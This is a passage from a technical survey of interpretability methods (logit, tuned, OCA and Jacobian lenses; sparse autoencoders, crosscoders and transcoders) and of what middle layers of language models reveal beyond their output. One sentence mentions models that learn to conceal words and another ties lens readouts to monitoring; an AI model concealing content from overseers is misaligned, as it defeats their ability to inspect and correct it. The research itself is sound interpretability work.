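Layer 4 introduces two coordinates with such high variance that they dominate the comparison of covariances between layers. With these two removed, the similarity between two layers declines steadily as they get farther apart. In many models the covariance also changes sharply at the last layer, which is especially bad for the logit lens because it decodes every earlier layer as if it used the last layer's representation.

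Covariance measures a code only indirectly, though. Suppose two coordinates have variances 4 and 1. A quarter turn swaps them and lowers the similarity to (4 × 1 + 1 × 4)/(4² + 1²) = 8/17, or about 0.47. But if both variances were 1, the turn would leave the covariance unchanged and the similarity at 1, even though every word had moved to a new direction. The similarity can also fall when something unrelated to any word becomes more variable.

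A more direct test applies the translator trained on one layer to another layer. Belrose and colleagues call the resulting loss in prediction quality the transfer penalty. In Pythia 12B it was low overall and lowest between neighbouring layers. Penalties were high where covariance similarity was low, with a rank correlation of −0.78, so the two measures probably reflect much the same drift. Moving a translator from a layer with the high-variance coordinates to one without them produced a larger penalty than the reverse.

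In this model, directions stay approximately the same between neighbouring layers, but less so between layers further apart. The orientation decoders in the macaque experiment showed a similar pattern.

Translators also keep working after the model is trained further. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, by comparing a lens trained only on LLaMA with one trained on Vicuna itself. The LLaMA lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte worse on general text and not significantly different on conversations. Fine-tuning evidently left the part of the representation that the tuned lens uses mostly intact.

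### Whether the lens uses what the model uses

A translator could match the model's final output by relying on features that the model doesn't use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, a method for finding the directions that most affect the lens's output and checking whether they also affect the model's.

The first step is to erase a direction v from the stream by replacing each state's component along v with the average component. If the average state is (1, 1) and v = (1, 0), then erasing v turns (3, 1) into (1, 1). The influence of v on a function f, which can be either the lens or the rest of the model, is the average KL divergence between its outputs before and after:

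σ(v; f) = average of D(f(h) ‖ f(h with v erased))

An optimiser searches for the direction with the greatest influence on the lens. It then repeats the search, each time looking for the most influential direction at right angles to all those already found. The researchers then erase each direction in the model itself and measure how much the model's real output changes.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but a small one on the model. The researchers also tested, on Pythia 160M, whether the outputs of the lens and the model change in the same way. They replaced the part of a state that lies in the lens's ten most influential directions with the corresponding part from another text. The change in the lens's output resembled the change in the model's output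 more closely at later layers, and somewhat more closely for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These results make it unlikely that the tuned lens's predictions are merely artifacts of the lens. They are weaker evidence about what the lens misses, because the search ranks directions by how much they influence the lens. It may miss some information the model uses, since directions with almost no influence on the lens still changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. One possible reason is that the researchers erased each direction at every token at once, which can remove information that later tokens would have retrieved through attention. Such information would do little to help a lens predict the next token from a single token's vector.

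### Translation or prediction?

If an affine map (a matrix and a constant) is enough to turn a middle layer's state into the final prediction, then only the prediction's coordinates seem to change between the layers, and the translator reverses that change. This reading is consistent with the smooth drift across layers, with how well a translator trained on one layer works on neighbouring layers, and with the results of causal basis extraction.

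But an affine map can also carry out a step of reasoning. Take a stream of two numbers in which the unembedding reads the score of "Mars" from the first and the score of "red" from the second. Two different networks have the state (1, 0) at a middle layer and (0, 1) at the end, so both output "red":

- In the *re-coding network*, the middle layer has already settled on "red" but stores it along the first coordinate. The later layers only rotate it into place.
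- In the *reasoning network*, the middle layer has worked out that the text is about Mars and stores "Mars" in the same code as the output. The later layers look up the planet's colour.

The logit lens gives "Mars" for both middle layers, which is wrong for the re-coding network and right for the reasoning network. A tuned lens learns a quarter turn in both cases and gives "red", which is the correct translation for the re-coding network but skips a step in the reasoning network. It is trained to match the final output in both cases, so its training doesn't distinguish them. We therefore can't tell from how well a tuned lens predicts the output whether the change it undoes was only a change in encoding.

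Inspecting the matrix A doesn't show how the model's code changed across layers either. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, studied how much of the translators' correction, A − I, is necessary. In GPT-2 Small, the best approximation that acts along only 64 independent directions captures just 59% of the correction's sum of squares. Reducing a trained translator to this approximation raised its KL divergence at the final layer by 54%. Yet a translator restricted to 64 directions from the start of training came within 7% of the full one. Very different matrices can therefore give nearly the same predictions, because they only have to give similar results on the states that the model actually produces.

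At early layers, the tuned lens may do hardly any translation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared the two lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the network, the linear part of the tuned lens was almost the identity, and the vectors it assigned to words had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the logit lens's vectors. When the researchers removed the constant b, the two lenses gave nearly the same readouts. This constant is the same for every text and can capture, for example, a general preference for common words. Because the tuned lens's advantage at these layers came from b, its better score there is not evidence that it has undone any drift.

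An affine map also can't capture all of the change between layers. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) proposed an alternative to the tuned lens, the optimal constant attention (OCA) lens, which uses the model's own later layers as the translator. It runs their feed-forward parts as usual on the last token's state, but replaces each layer's attention output with a constant vector, trained to reproduce the final output as closely as possible. The last token's state can then receive no more information from other tokens, but the layers can still apply non-linear processing to the information it already holds.

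On GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers like the model in nostalgebraist's examples, the OCA lens had a clearly lower prediction loss than the tuned lens. Its loss fell below 0.01 around layer 35, while the tuned lens didn't get that low at any layer. The OCA lens has at most 48 × 1,600 = 76,800 trained parameters for one layer, compared with 1,600² = 2.56 million in a single tuned lens matrix A. When directions were erased, the OCA lens's outputs also changed more like the model's outputs than the tuned lens's did, at every layer. Li and Janson point out that a linear map can rely on directions that only predict what attention will bring in later, and the OCA lens is less able to do this.

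The low loss means that, on average, the state at layer 35 already contains nearly everything GPT-2-XL needs for its prediction. The remaining layers mostly process that information, partly in ways that no rotation could match. The OCA lens could also resolve the "plasma" case, because if it output "plasma" at a layer where the logit lens did not, the copy would already have arrived in another form. However, the OCA lens has the same target as the tuned lens and can skip steps in the same way. It would run the reasoning network's lookup and output "red".

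A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, but its readouts can still differ from that output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave language models sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes for which one can calculate the correct probability of each next token. Ordinary tuned lenses at middle layers came closer to the correct probabilities than the final output did, so the later layers had moved away from a better prediction. These readouts showed something that the output alone does not, but they were still predictions of the next token. The translator's training does not reward it for preserving a concept that the model computes for another purpose.

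### A lens built from the model's own sensitivities

Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find words that a model is ready to say at some point, whether or not it is about to say them. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Here it lists how much each number in the final vector changes when one slightly changes each number in the middle one. The researchers compute it for many tokens in a thousand texts, including the effects on later tokens, and take the average, J. The lens is then

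JLens(h) = LogitLens(Jh)

The four lenses differ in how they get from the middle layer's state h to the vector that goes into the unembedding:

| Lens | Step before the unembedding | What determines this step |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | The assumption of a shared code |
| Tuned lens | Ah + b | Training to match the final output |
| OCA lens | Later layers, with constant attention outputs | Training to match the final output |
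| J-lens | Jh | The average effect of small changes to h |

Averaging over texts can separate the two toy networks. The re-coding network rotates its vector in every text, so J is a quarter turn and the J-lens gives "red". Suppose the reasoning network looks up the colour only in the one text in ten that requires it, and otherwise keeps "Mars". The average then sends (1, 0) to 0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (0.9, 0.1), and the J-lens gives "Mars" even in a text that requires the colour. A tuned lens also trains on many texts, but it can use correlations. If the state also encodes that the text requires a colour, the translator can raise the scores of all common colours, and "red" may overtake "Mars" before the model has looked anything up.

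Something similar happened in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose layers Gurnee and colleagues number from 0 to 100 by percentage of depth. On a question about the colour of Mars, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments of words below layer 58. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, and "Mars" appeared at most among its lower-ranked readouts.

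The researchers then assembled six sets of prompts that each require an intermediate concept found in neither the input nor the output. The J-lens recovered these concepts most reliably on all six sets, though it was only slightly ahead of the logit lens on two. The tuned lens came last. On two sets it recovered almost nothing, probably because the next token at the position they examined was only a full stop or a line break. When the researchers measured how well each lens predicts the model's next token, the tuned lens was the best at every depth, and the J-lens was the worst through most of the network.

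The six sets favour the J-lens somewhat, because they contain only cases where the answer of interest differs from the output. But these are the cases that would matter for monitoring. The 2023 finding that the tuned lens is better than the logit lens still holds for the tuned lens's original purpose, predicting the output from a middle layer. For studying what happens in the layers before the output, evidence from newer models favours the older logit lens over the tuned lens, and the J-lens over both.

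The J-lens also suggests that the code changes less evenly across layers than the covariances of Pythia 12B implied. Gurnee and colleagues compared layers by the similarities between different words' J-lens vectors. The layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third of the network, a long middle stretch, and a few layers at the end that mainly prepare the next token. Rotations don't affect this comparison, so the boundaries mark changes in how words relate to each other. They caution that some models have more gradual transitions, that testing only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper, and that the early block could be an artefact of the lens.

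One of their experiments located the first boundary without a lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with varying blends of two countries' input vectors. In the early layers, the state moved from one country to the other in step with the blend. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country and switched abruptly to the other at some threshold. An affine map sends evenly spaced points to evenly spaced points, so it can neither produce such a switch nor undo it. Although models never receive blended countries in ordinary use, this is good evidence that the network does something non-linear at that depth.

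### Two directions for the same word

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) tested the J-lens outside Anthropic on Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model from Google with 34 layers. Each lens assigns every word a direction. The logit lens uses the word's vector in the unembedding at every layer. The J-lens uses the change to the middle state that would raise the word's score most on average. If the code stayed the same throughout the network, the two directions would coincide. Over 203 words, their average cosine similarity was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20, 0.51 at layer 27 and 0.79 at layer 33. For most of the network, a word's two directions are closer to perpendicular than to parallel.

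The logit lens's direction and the J-lens's direction both work, but for different purposes. Zahedi and colleagues first tried to change the model's answer directly by adding a word's direction to the state of the last token. With the logit lens's direction, the word became the top prediction in at least 90% of cases from layer 6, 7 or 8 onwards, depending on the task. The J-lens's direction didn't reach that rate until somewhere between layers 22 and 30. The residual connections carry the logit lens's direction to the output almost unchanged, as one would expect from nostalgebraist's argument about shared codes. However, the added vector was as long as the state itself, so the result shows that later layers don't erase a strong signal in the final code. It doesn't show that the model normally stores its conclusions in that code at layer 7.

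They then tried to change what the model was reasoning about. For example, in a prompt that asks for the capital of France, they removed the "France" direction from the state of the token "France" and added the "Japan" direction. With J-lens directions at layer 20, the model gave the new country's capital for 73% of the pairs they tested, compared with 2% with logit lens directions at the same layer. On a task about products and the companies that make them, the figures were 45% and 16% at layer 21. The direction that makes Gemma say "France" is therefore mostly different from the one its later layers use to work out facts about France, and a tool limited to one direction per word could use only one of them.

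The J-lens also assumes some consistency, because it uses a single average matrix for each layer. Zahedi and colleagues tried the same kind of swap on antonyms and on translations from English to French, and neither lens's directions worked for more than 7% of the pairs. Copying the whole state from a prompt with the other word worked for 80–88%, so the state did contain the information. At a country's own token, the J-lens ranked the country first or second among all words from layer 1 onwards. For the words in the antonym and translation tasks, the typical rank at layer 4 was only around 200, and words with many dictionary senses ranked lowest. "Flat" has 24 senses in the database they used, while "decorative" has one. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that the average keeps the effects a word has in every context, and that a word with many senses has few consistent effects until the context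 has settled which sense is meant, at around layer 16.

It is also unclear how well the J-lens works on small or old models. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large commercial models and leave open whether smaller ones have the same structure. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, reports an unsuccessful replication attempt on GPT-2, the model on which the logit lens was first used.

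All of these methods decode only a small part of the stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* finds that the directions involved in prediction take up little of it. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens directions active at any one time explain at most 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions would. Much of the drift seen in the covariances may therefore involve information that these lenses can't decode into words, such as grammar or the model's internal bookkeeping.

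## Which features persist through a language model's layers, and which are replaced?

The lenses can only show what resembles a word. A sparse autoencoder has no such limit. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activation h from a few directions, chosen from a dictionary of thousands:

z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Here z lists how active each feature is, σ sets most of these numbers to zero, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Each column of D is one feature's direction. Researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer, and the features in each are in arbitrary order, so feature 500 in one dictionary has no connection with feature 500 in the next. To find out whether a feature persists, researchers first have to look for its counterpart in the other dictionary.

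### Matching features between layers

One method matches each feature to the feature in the next layer whose direction has the highest cosine similarity, and accepts the match if the similarity exceeds some threshold. The other method runs text through the model and compares when the features are active. *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (2024) requires a correlation above 80% to count a feature as persisting from a model to its fine-tuned version, and the same test can work between layers.

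The two methods can produce opposite results. If a layer rotates a feature's direction from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the cosine similarity is 0 but the activity is perfectly correlated. Matching by activity can also wrongly count a step of reasoning as a persisting feature. If a model recalled "red" every time a text mentioned Mars, and at no other time, an early "Mars" feature and a late "red" feature would be active on the same tokens and would be matched.

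Similarity between features in different layers varies continuously. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) reports a similarity of 0.579 between a feature for brands such as HTC and a next-layer feature for computer brands and components, and 0.129 between a feature for hats and one for university names. Whether a pair counts as the same feature or as two related ones depends on the chosen similarity threshold.

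Whether a feature passes a similarity threshold can also depend on how many layers the comparison spans. Suppose a feature starts as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and each of the next five layers adds a half-strength copy along a new coordinate. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers is always at least 0.89, but the similarity between the original vector and the final one, (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), is 0.67. At a threshold of 0.7, the feature persists through each step but not across all five. A probe with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) would still read the feature perfectly at every layer.

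A larger dictionary can also make the same representation look more persistent across layers. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points from a circle. Larger dictionaries divided the circle into more arcs, with a feature for each. If two layers each have four evenly spaced directions around the circle, a feature in one can be up to 45 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the other, a cosine of 0.71. With 24 directions, it is never more than 7.5 degrees away, a cosine of 0.99. Michaud and his co-authors leave open whether dictionaries for real models split features this way.

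*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) found that matching features between layers of Llama-3.1-8B worked best at an intermediate level of sparsity and became harder when more than 100 features were active at once.

### How many features survive each layer

Cho, Wu and colleagues reported persistence figures for public dictionaries of two models in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (July 2026). GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 24,576 features each, and Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with 16,384 each. The table gives the share of features with no match in the next layer at a cosine threshold of 0.3.

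| Transition | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| First to second layer | 86.8% | 82.8% |
| Second to third layer | 16.0% | 51.9% |
| Later transitions | about 30–40% | under 5% |

The cosine threshold of 0.3 is lenient, because it counts two directions as matching even when they are about 73 degrees apart, which is much closer to perpendicular than to parallel. It is still well above chance. In GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, the closest match to a given direction among 24,576 random ones would typically have a cosine of about 0.15.

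Both models replace most of their first-layer features in the next layer. Cho and colleagues suggest that the first layer mainly encodes which token is present, before attention has brought in much information from other positions. In GPT-2 Small, 91% of the features that respond to a single word and its variants are in the first layer. This explanation fits Gemma less well. Gemma replaces its first-layer features almost as abruptly, but no layer has more than 6% of its single-word features.

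After that, the models differ in the share of features they keep at each transition, and the difference compounds. If each later transition in GPT-2 Small kept 65% of features, independently of which ones had lasted before, only about 2% of third-layer features would survive to the last layer. In Gemma, keeping 95% each time would leave about 31%. The true shares are probably higher, because some kinds of feature last longer than others. Across the first transition, single-word features had a similarity 10.7 standard deviations above that of random pairs, compared with 4.0 for other features. The most similar pairs also tended to keep their meaning. When Cho and colleagues compared automatically written descriptions of matched features in GPT-2 Small, the average similarity was 0.68 for the closest matches and 0.16 for the weakest.

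Another measure from the same work reverses the ranking of the two models. It compares the subspaces spanned by the 50 main directions of adjacent layers' dictionaries, scoring their overlap from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). In GPT-2 Small the overlap is 0.26 at the first transition and then stays above 0.9. In Gemma it starts at 0.23, stays between 0.34 and 0.42 for the next four transitions, and averages 0.51 after that. GPT-2 Small therefore keeps its main subspace while losing about a third of its individual features at each step, whereas Gemma keeps more of its individual features but less of its main subspace. One possible reason is that Gemma's features spread more evenly over its 2,304 dimensions, so small shifts change which 50 directions count as the main ones. The dictionaries also come from different training recipes, so the contrast may not reflect a difference between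 the models.

### From structure to meaning to output

These percentages count every feature equally, but some features are active far more often than others. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied the features of Gemma-2-2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Their results suggest that these dense features reflect something in the model, although many researchers had suspected they were a by-product of training the dictionary. The team removed the subspace that the dense features span from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new dictionary on the rest. Hardly any dense features appeared in the new dictionary.

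The kinds of dense feature change with depth:

- *Early layers* have features that track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others that separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words.
- *Middle layers* have features that stay active over long stretches of text and follow its current topic.
- *The last layers* have features that control the output. Some raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter, and others adjust how certain the prediction is.

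Features that track the distance from the start of the whole input don't follow this progression from structure to meaning to output, but occur throughout the model. The team explained fewer than half of the dense features.

The subspaces that the dense features span also fall into groups. Layers 0–4 share one subspace and layers 10–22 share another, while the last few layers differ sharply from both. This can be consistent with the finding that under 5% of Gemma's features change at each later transition, because few features are dense. At layer 25, the 21 dense features for initial letters make up 20% of all dense features, which implies about 105 dense features out of 16,384, or 0.6%. A layer could replace all of its dense features and barely affect the overall percentage, although each one is active on at least a tenth of the tokens.

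The topic features raise another problem with asking whether a feature stays the same. At layer 12, two features with opposite directions separated topics within a text. In one text they separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another they separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along directions like these and asked an AI judge which feature's example passages the resulting text resembled. For the pairs where steering worked best, the judge was unsure in only 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts. The direction seems to mark whichever topic is current, so it can stay fixed while its meaning changes from text to text, and neither matching method would detect the change.

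### Following a feature as its direction changes

Instead of training a dictionary for each layer and matching the features afterwards, one can train a single dictionary on all layers together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced this tool, the crosscoder, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. It reads the activations a₁ to a_L of all L layers, computes one list of feature activities f, and rebuilds every layer from that list:

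f = ReLU(Σₗ Eₗaₗ + b)

âₗ = Dₗf + cₗ

Each feature has one activity but a separate direction for each layer, which is its column dₗᵢ in Dₗ. Training minimises

Σₗ ‖aₗ − âₗ‖² + Σᵢ fᵢ Σₗ ‖dₗᵢ‖

The left-hand sum is the reconstruction error. The right-hand sum penalizes active features, weighted by the total length of their directions. If a feature does not contribute at some layer, the penalty shrinks its direction there towards zero.

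In the network that turns "striped" from (1, 0) at one layer to (0, 1) at the next, a crosscoder needs only one feature, with a separate direction for each layer. When the feature's activity is 1, the penalty is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2, the same as for two features in separate dictionaries. But the crosscoder represents the concept with the same feature at both layers, and the feature's two directions show the turn. The crosscoder's loss does not reward similar directions across layers, whereas the global concept vector's training penalises disagreement between layers' scores.

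Lindsey's team trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer language model and compared it with 18 separate dictionaries, one per layer. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, so the layers contain a lot of duplicated structure. In large training runs, however, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the separate dictionaries to reach the same loss.

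Most features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side of it, sometimes abruptly but often gradually. Many had sizeable directions at most or all layers. These directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially even across layers where the feature stayed strong. Some features kept nearly the same direction for as long as they lasted, while at least one persisted through the whole model with a rapidly changing direction. Lindsey and colleagues, who present all of this as preliminary work, conclude that the residual stream doesn't just carry these features along passively.

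A smaller experiment suggests where the drift comes from. The team trained a crosscoder on the stream entering a feed-forward layer and on what that layer writes back. Some features appeared only in the input, some only in the output, and some in both. For features in both, the input and output directions were positively correlated on average, but only weakly. The layer seems to relay many features without any non-linear change, but in a different direction. If it adds these copies to the stream, a feature's direction will drift, as in the example with half-strength copies, even if the layer computes nothing new about the concept. One feature found only in the output responds to words for uniqueness in general, and its strongest inputs are features for particular words such as "special" or "exceptional". A feed-forward layer can therefore change the direction of old features and compute new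 ones in the same step.

A crosscoder can't always distinguish drift, where one concept's direction changes across layers, from inference, where the model derives a second concept from the first. If the model recalls "red" in every text that mentions Mars, the crosscoder could use a single feature with a "Mars" direction in early layers and a "red" direction in later ones, and so represent an inference as drift. If the model recalls the colour in only some of those texts, "Mars" is sometimes active without "red", which favours learning two features.

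A long direction at a layer is also weak evidence that the feature depends on that layer. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers and removed the input from one layer at a time. They divided the sum of the resulting changes in a feature's activity by the largest change, which gives 1 if the feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all of them. By this measure, features in Pythia-410M depended on about two layers on average, but the same calculation using the lengths of the directions gave more than 7. This difference is not necessarily a fault, because one layer may be enough to detect a feature that is present in several.

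Demou and colleagues do treat it as a fault. They built all the layers' directions from shared components and hid random layers during training so that features would have to draw on several of them. They then tested how well individual features in Gemma-2-2B identify categories such as the topic of a news article. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 51.2 for the standard crosscoder and 64.8 for separate dictionaries. Shared components alone raised it to 81.9. Hiding layers as well lowered it to 73.0, but only this combination made features depend on more layers.

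Cross-layer transcoders use a similar idea to trace computations. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict what the feed-forward parts of that layer and all later layers will write. This shortens the explanation, because a feature that persists for ten layers appears once instead of ten times, but it can also omit real steps. Suppose a model computes B from A at one layer and C from B at the next. A transcoder feature that reads A can write both B and C directly, which takes one active feature instead of two. The transcoder would predict the right output but wrongly imply that changing B would not affect C. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this error in a toy model whose true computation is known, and finds that common sparsity penalties encourage it. There is preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in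 real language models.

### How much of the replacement comes from the dictionary?

Two dictionaries can differ even if they describe the same layer. A feature with no match in the next layer's dictionary may therefore still be present in that layer, but divided differently among the dictionary's entries.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and varying only the random starting weights. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the others), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

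Unstable features rarely reappear individually, but together they span nearly the same subspace in every dictionary, so they are not simply noise. A simulation shows how this can happen. It generated activations from 100 known features, 80 of them spread over 32 dimensions and 20 confined to a single plane. Dictionaries trained on this data recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because there are many ways to divide up a crowded plane. Removing the unstable features from the model damaged its predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

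This doesn't make the learned directions arbitrary. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026, *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*) tested how well the separate effects of features on a model's behaviour add up to their joint effect. In all 18 settings, the effects added up better for the learned directions than for random rotations of them within the same subspace.

The dictionaries are unlikely to explain the abrupt change after the first layer. In GPT-2 Small, 86.8% of the first layer's features have no match in the second layer's dictionary, but 84% of the second layer's features have a match in the third layer, so the second layer's dictionary can't be badly unusual. The overlap between the main subspaces is also close to chance at the first transition, even though different training runs reproduce main subspaces well.

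The later losses of 30–40% in GPT-2 Small are less certain. For this model, Cho and colleagues used an older type of dictionary, with a ReLU and no fixed number of active features. Gerasimov and colleagues found dictionaries of that general type more reproducible, with 76–81% of features stable and under 1% unstable, even at the stricter threshold of 0.7. Random starting weights alone therefore probably don't explain the losses. But the same team found that features with a match in the next layer were mostly stable, so the features that seem to disappear between layers are disproportionately those that a second dictionary for the same layer would have missed.

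The amount of training data can make an even larger difference. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. They matched features to the reference dictionary in two ways, by the weights that detect them and by their directions. In the table, "same counterpart" means that both methods chose the same reference feature, and "close match" means that both similarities were also above 0.7. BatchTopK is a newer type of dictionary that fixes the average number of active features.

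| Training tokens | ReLU, same counterpart | ReLU, close match | BatchTopK, same counterpart | BatchTopK, close match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% | 83.5% | 28.9% |

With 50 million tokens, both types rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the reference. Even so, 71% of the features in the BatchTopK dictionaries would count as replaced under the strict criterion, although the layer was the same. A looser criterion can match features that respond to different things. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens responded to medical terms, while its counterpart in the reference dictionary responded to mathematical expressions and code. The threshold of 0.3 used for GPT-2 Small and Gemma may therefore hide some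 real replacements, while differences between dictionaries create false ones.

The choice of dictionary affects how important a feature seems. Cho and colleagues deleted single-word features from Gemma-3-1B and checked whether the word's rank in a logit lens readout at the same layer stayed within twice its previous value. It did for 90.8% of features from one family of dictionaries and 68.4% from another, so the model looks more redundant when studied with the first family.

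To measure persistence more fairly, researchers could train several dictionaries for each layer and compare the match rate between layers with the match rate within one layer, using the same threshold and type of dictionary. If 75% of features reappeared in another dictionary for the same layer and 65% in one for the next layer, 35% would seem to be lost between layers, but the change of layer would account for only 10 of those 35 percentage points.

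## What can be read in the middle layers that the output does not show?

Researchers have found information in the middle layers that the output does not show, including answers that the model later discards, steps between a question and its answer, and words that the model has learned to conceal. Forcing these layers to agree with the last layer could lose that information. Some newer models also do part of their reasoning in activations instead of text.

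Finding such content does not prove that the model uses it. In stronger experiments, researchers remove the content (ablation) or replace it with the activation from a different input (activation patching), then check whether the output changes.

### Answers that later layers overwrite

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models up to 40 labeled examples of a classification task, followed by a new case to classify. The labels were all correct in some prompts and consistently wrong in others, so that every positive review was labeled "negative" and vice versa. The team then used the logit lens to read the answer at each layer of 11 models, on 14 datasets.

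In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with right and wrong examples. The two accuracies then diverged sharply, and accuracy with wrong examples fell from there to the output. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, they diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

When the output label is wrong, a tool that forced every layer to match the output would give the wrong label throughout, even where a middle layer favoured the right one.

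Deleting all of GPT-J's layers after the 16th raises its accuracy with wrong examples. This is the same operation as reading layer 16 with the logit lens, though, so it adds no independent evidence. Deleting only some parts of those layers tells us more:

| What GPT-J runs | Accuracy, wrong examples | Accuracy, right examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| No late layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
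| No late attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| No late feed-forward parts | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Almost all of the damage comes from late attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier tokens. Halawi and his co-authors traced part of it to five heads, about 1% of the total, which attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class. If "tomato" and "kale" are labeled "sport", such a head makes the model more likely to label "beet" as "sport" too. Removing the five heads narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with correctly and incorrectly labeled examples by 38.9% on average, while removing five random heads barely helped. The team picked the heads using a separate toy dataset, so selection is unlikely to explain the result.

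GPT-J is the clearest case. When GPT-NeoX was given wrong examples, deleting its late layers raised accuracy only from 45.2% to 46.1%, a gain of less than one standard error.

Following the examples isn't necessarily a mistake, since a user might have swapped the labels on purpose. But the output alone can't show whether the model failed to recognise a positive review or recognised it and then followed the examples.

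Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to find this effect in BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens could not show it because its readouts are generally poor. With wrong examples in the prompt, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the output. The tuned lens can differ from the output here, even though it is trained to match it, because its translators learn from ordinary text, in which heads that copy wrong labels probably matter little.

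*In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports a more abrupt version in the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B. At layers 9–11, the correct answer could be read with the logit lens nearly 100% of the time, with or without misleading labels. By layer 14, this had dropped to 0% with misleading labels and 49% without them, so the misleading labels account for only about half of the decline. Patching the five most influential layers together recovered 89.2% of the difference between the two conditions. But the best single layer recovered only 6.7%, and three of the five lie before the drop, so the patching does not show that the effect arises in the layers where the drop occurs.

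### Steps on the way to an answer

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first work out that the performer is John Lennon and then recall that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for bridge entities in six models, using 82,020 such questions. They dropped questions that a model could answer without the first entity or the first relation, because it might have used a shortcut.

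They read states with a method called Patchscopes. It copies a state into a different prompt that leads the model to name and describe an entity, then lets the model continue writing, so the model's own layers decode the state. The table shows how often this worked for questions the models answered correctly, and the average layer at which it first worked. The last column covers questions the models got wrong.

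| Model (layers) | Bridge, read at the end of the first step | Answer, read at the last token | Wrong answers fixed by back-patching the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 73%, layer 16.2 | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 71%, layer 16.9 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 86%, layer 30.7 | 58% |
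| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 77%, layer 13.5 | 62% |

In every model, the bridge tends to appear before the answer. In LLaMA 2 13B, Patchscopes could decode the bridge from the early layers. When the researchers applied the unembedding directly, which reads each layer in the final layer's terms, the bridge was among the top words only in later layers.

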